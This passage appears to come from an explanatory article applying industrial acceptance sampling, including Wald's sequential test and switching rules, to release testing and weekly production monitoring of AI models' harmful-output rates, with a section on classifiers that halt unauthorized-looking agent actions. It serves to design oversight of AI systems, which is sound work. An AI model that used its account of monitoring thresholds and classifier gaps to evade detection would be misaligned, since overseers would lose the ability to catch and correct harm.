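2. If two, three or four are harmful, grade another 890 uses. Accept the model if the two samples together contain at most four harmful outputs.

The consumer's risk is just under 10% and the producer's risk is about 3%. Extending the sample is legitimate here because the plan included the second stage from the start.

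Sequential plans take the idea further and allow a decision after every output. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test, during World War II. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a model at p2 than a model at p1. For the running example, it works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each harmful output, multiply the score by 5, because such an output is five times as likely from a model at 0.5% as from one at 0.1%.
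3. For each harmless output, multiply the score by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.
4. Reject the model if the score reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 18. Accept it if the score falls to β/(1 − α), which is about 0.105.

A model passes if its first 562 outputs are all harmless, and each harmful output adds about 402 to the number it needs. It fails if a second harmful output appears within the first 83 outputs, or a third within the first 486. Wald's two limits are approximations. In this example, the actual producer's risk is about 3% and the consumer's risk is slightly above 10%, so a tester who must keep the consumer's risk to 10% should require a few more harmless outputs.

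The table gives the average number of outputs graded under each plan, assuming that testers stop as soon as a fail is certain:

| True harmful-output rate | Running plan | Double plan | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,320 | 1,080 | 870 |
| 0.2% | 1,230 | 1,240 | 1,170 |
| 0.3% | 1,070 | 1,210 | 1,140 |
| 0.5% | 770 | 940 | 720 |
| 1% | 400 | 500 | 290 |

Wald's test saves about a third of the grading when the model is good, but nothing when the harmful-output rate is 0.3%, where the results tend not to clearly favor a pass or a fail. The double plan can require grading up to 1,780 outputs. Wald's test has no fixed maximum, so the testers would have to set one in advance and recalculate the risks. NIST describes the choice as a tradeoff between less inspection on average and the added complexity and unpredictable daily workload.

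The saving from sequential testing matters little for chatbot answers, which are cheap to grade. It matters more when each unit is eight hours of work by an expert attacker or a long agent run in a simulated company.

### After release

A developer can check a release test's prediction by grading a random sample of production traffic with the same definition of harm and the same graders. The developer should expect somewhat worse results than in the test. Among models with a true rate of 0.3%, those that pass the running plan have an average of 2.2 harmful outputs in their samples, because samples with four or more fail. That average suggests a rate of about 0.16%, so the rate in production will on average be almost twice the test rate even if nothing has changed.

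Suppose the release test found two harmful outputs and a production sample of the same size finds eight. If the rate were the same in both, each of the ten would be equally likely to come from either sample, and at least eight would come from production about 5% of the time. Because samples that pass tend to understate the harmful-output rate, this result is a reason to grade more traffic but doesn't yet prove that the model has gotten worse.

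A trigger for withdrawal needs its own calculation because the developer will apply it repeatedly. If testers grade 1,336 production uses every week and withdraw the model whenever they find at least four harmful ones, a model that stays at the acceptable rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance of a false alarm within a year. Raising the trigger to seven cuts that chance to about 2%. A model at 0.5% then has an even chance of setting off the trigger each week, so the developer would take two weeks on average to catch it. At a million uses a day, the model would produce about 70,000 harmful outputs in that time. For the gravest harms, one confirmed case should be enough to withdraw the model.

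The factory rules for switching between normal and tightened inspection are more useful here than at the release gate. They need a series of lots from one process, and weekly samples of one unchanged model come close to that. Applied to weekly samples under the running plan, the military rule of tightening inspection after two rejections in five lots separates models much better than a single test does:

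| True harmful-output rate | Fails in a given week | Fails at least twice in five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 28% | 43% |
| 0.3% | 57% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A model at 0.3% that passed the gate by luck is likely to be caught within five weeks. A model at 0.1% also has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting the condition within a year, so meeting it should lead to an investigation and a stricter limit, such as two harmful outputs instead of three, before anyone withdraws the model. Under the military standard, inspection returns to normal after five consecutive passes, and can be reduced after ten consecutive passes under normal inspection if production is steady. An AI developer should be slower to reduce inspection, because attackers keep improving even when the model stays the same.

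Developers can also monitor all traffic instead of a sample. OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions to automatically stop activity that looks unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the API ends. This can prevent harm that a weekly count would only record. But classifiers make errors, so the developer still needs a carefully labeled random sample, not just the number of stops, to estimate the harmful-output rate.

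A pass doesn't carry over when the weights, system prompt, filters or tools change, because any such change creates a new system. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day has different opportunities to do harm than a chatbot, so a sample of chatbot traffic provides little evidence of the agent's harmful-output rate, and a release gate would require a new sample of agent runs.

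A developer that changes its system prompt every week and runs the full test each time would grade about 70,000 outputs a year, and its product would almost certainly fail at least once even if its harmful-output rate stayed at 0.1%. For minor edits, the developer could instead run the old and new versions on the same recent prompts, and run the full test only if the new version does worse. It should also repeat the full test on a fixed schedule to catch small changes that add up to a large one.
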